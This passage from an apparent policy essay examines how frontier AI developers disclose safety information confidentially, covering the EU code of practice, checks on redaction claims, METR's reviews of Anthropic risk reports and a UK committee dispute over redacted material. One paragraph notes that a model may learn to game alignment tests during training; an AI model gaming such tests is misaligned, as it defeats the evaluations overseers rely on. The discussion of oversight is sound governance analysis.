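The European Union relies more on confidential disclosure. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the EU's code is voluntary because developers may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. For the most capable models, signatories to the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) give the EU's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model. They publish summaries when these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may leave out material that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

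The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* also commits signatories to keeping each model's documentation up to date. The AI Act annex underlying that duty covers the number of parameters, the training data, the computation and the energy used. Anyone with all of this information could do the calculation in the invented case, and probably several better ones. Collecting it is defensible only because the full file goes to officials who must keep it confidential.

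### Testing a developer's claim

A developer could make the mosaic argument by claiming that a redaction is "necessary" because a harmless-looking detail would complete a trade secret for a rival. A regulator can ask what a sceptical judge would ask, and can go further because it deals with the same few companies year after year. It could read the desk's record in confidence and repeat the reconstruction test with its own model, with and without the redacted passage. It should pick some redactions at random, since a developer will offer its most convincing ones. In the invented case, the developer would pass if it had deleted the exact energy figure, but the regulator should then ask why the developer hadn't published a range.

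The regulator should also compare what a developer withholds with what it chooses to publish. OpenAI and Anthropic both published their loss curves in late 2026, accepting that rivals would benefit. Either company may still have good reasons to withhold something else, but it would be hard for them to argue that adding a rounded safety score to what is already public would reveal too much.

If the redactions fall mainly on unflattering results, embarrassment is a likelier explanation than competition. The President's order forbids classifying information to prevent embarrassment. The California and New York clauses don't explicitly forbid redacting for that reason, but they don't list it as a permitted reason either. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) acknowledges that developers may be reluctant to reveal inadequate internal processes, and suggests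 that outside reviewers could agree to keep their findings confidential. That might make the reviews franker, but the public would learn least about the companies with the worst processes.

### Readers who see more than the public

Outside researchers need more than summaries. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science of how people might lose control of AI is too immature for auditors to only verify companies' claims. There are no settled methods of measurement, and a good score on an alignment test may only mean that the model learned to game the test during training. If she is right, it isn't enough for a regulator to certify a conclusion, because other researchers must be able to debate the evidence.

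Giving vetted readers access is a compromise, and Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows what it can achieve. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the public version described AI's speed-up of research as "not yet" a factor of 2. In the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR, which read both versions, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording coarsened the figure in a way that made the result sound more reassuring, which only someone who had seen the original could point out.

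The terms of access matter because they affect what a reviewer can publish. Anthropic could veto publication of METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) or redact any part of it, though it made no redactions. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models in use in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

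*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends terms like the later ones, with narrow redaction rights for the developer and editorial control for the evaluator. It notes that METR's broader report on several developers lacks some supporting context and doesn't publicly mark each gap. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) adds that a developer who withholds evidence should state that it exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers. This seems to risk little, since a rival can rarely do much just by knowing that some evidence exists.

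A dispute in Britain has tested how far such access should extend. In November, METR reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate, but Anthropic had redacted much of the supporting detail. A House of Commons committee asked for the full text, and Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland refused on 4 December. White (2026) wrote in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the redacted information was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, but she accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify.

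The committee's chair replied the same day in a letter also titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026). He accepted that the company might have a case against publication and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. His argument is stronger so far, because White's letter objects to what rivals would learn, and a confidential copy wouldn't go to them. Anthropic could reasonably worry about leaks, but it would then have to explain why a supervised reading room wouldn't be enough. White's letter also doesn't show whether the redacted passages are sensitive by themselves or only in combination, so a reader can't judge whether a shorter redaction would do.

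Access can be partial. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes proposals that range from sampling a model's answers to secure enclaves, where an assessor can check a model's weights under technical controls. A developer could publish a random sample of its logs, with customers' details and timestamps removed, and let vetted researchers query the full set on the developer's computers. Researchers could then check whether a score came from a faulty test, and the developer could record what each researcher had seen.

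Attackers also target vetted readers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May, trying unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint it had accidentally exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. But an evaluator that works with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI may hold confidential facts about all four, and a thief who got into its files could combine those facts in ways none of the companies could have checked beforehand.
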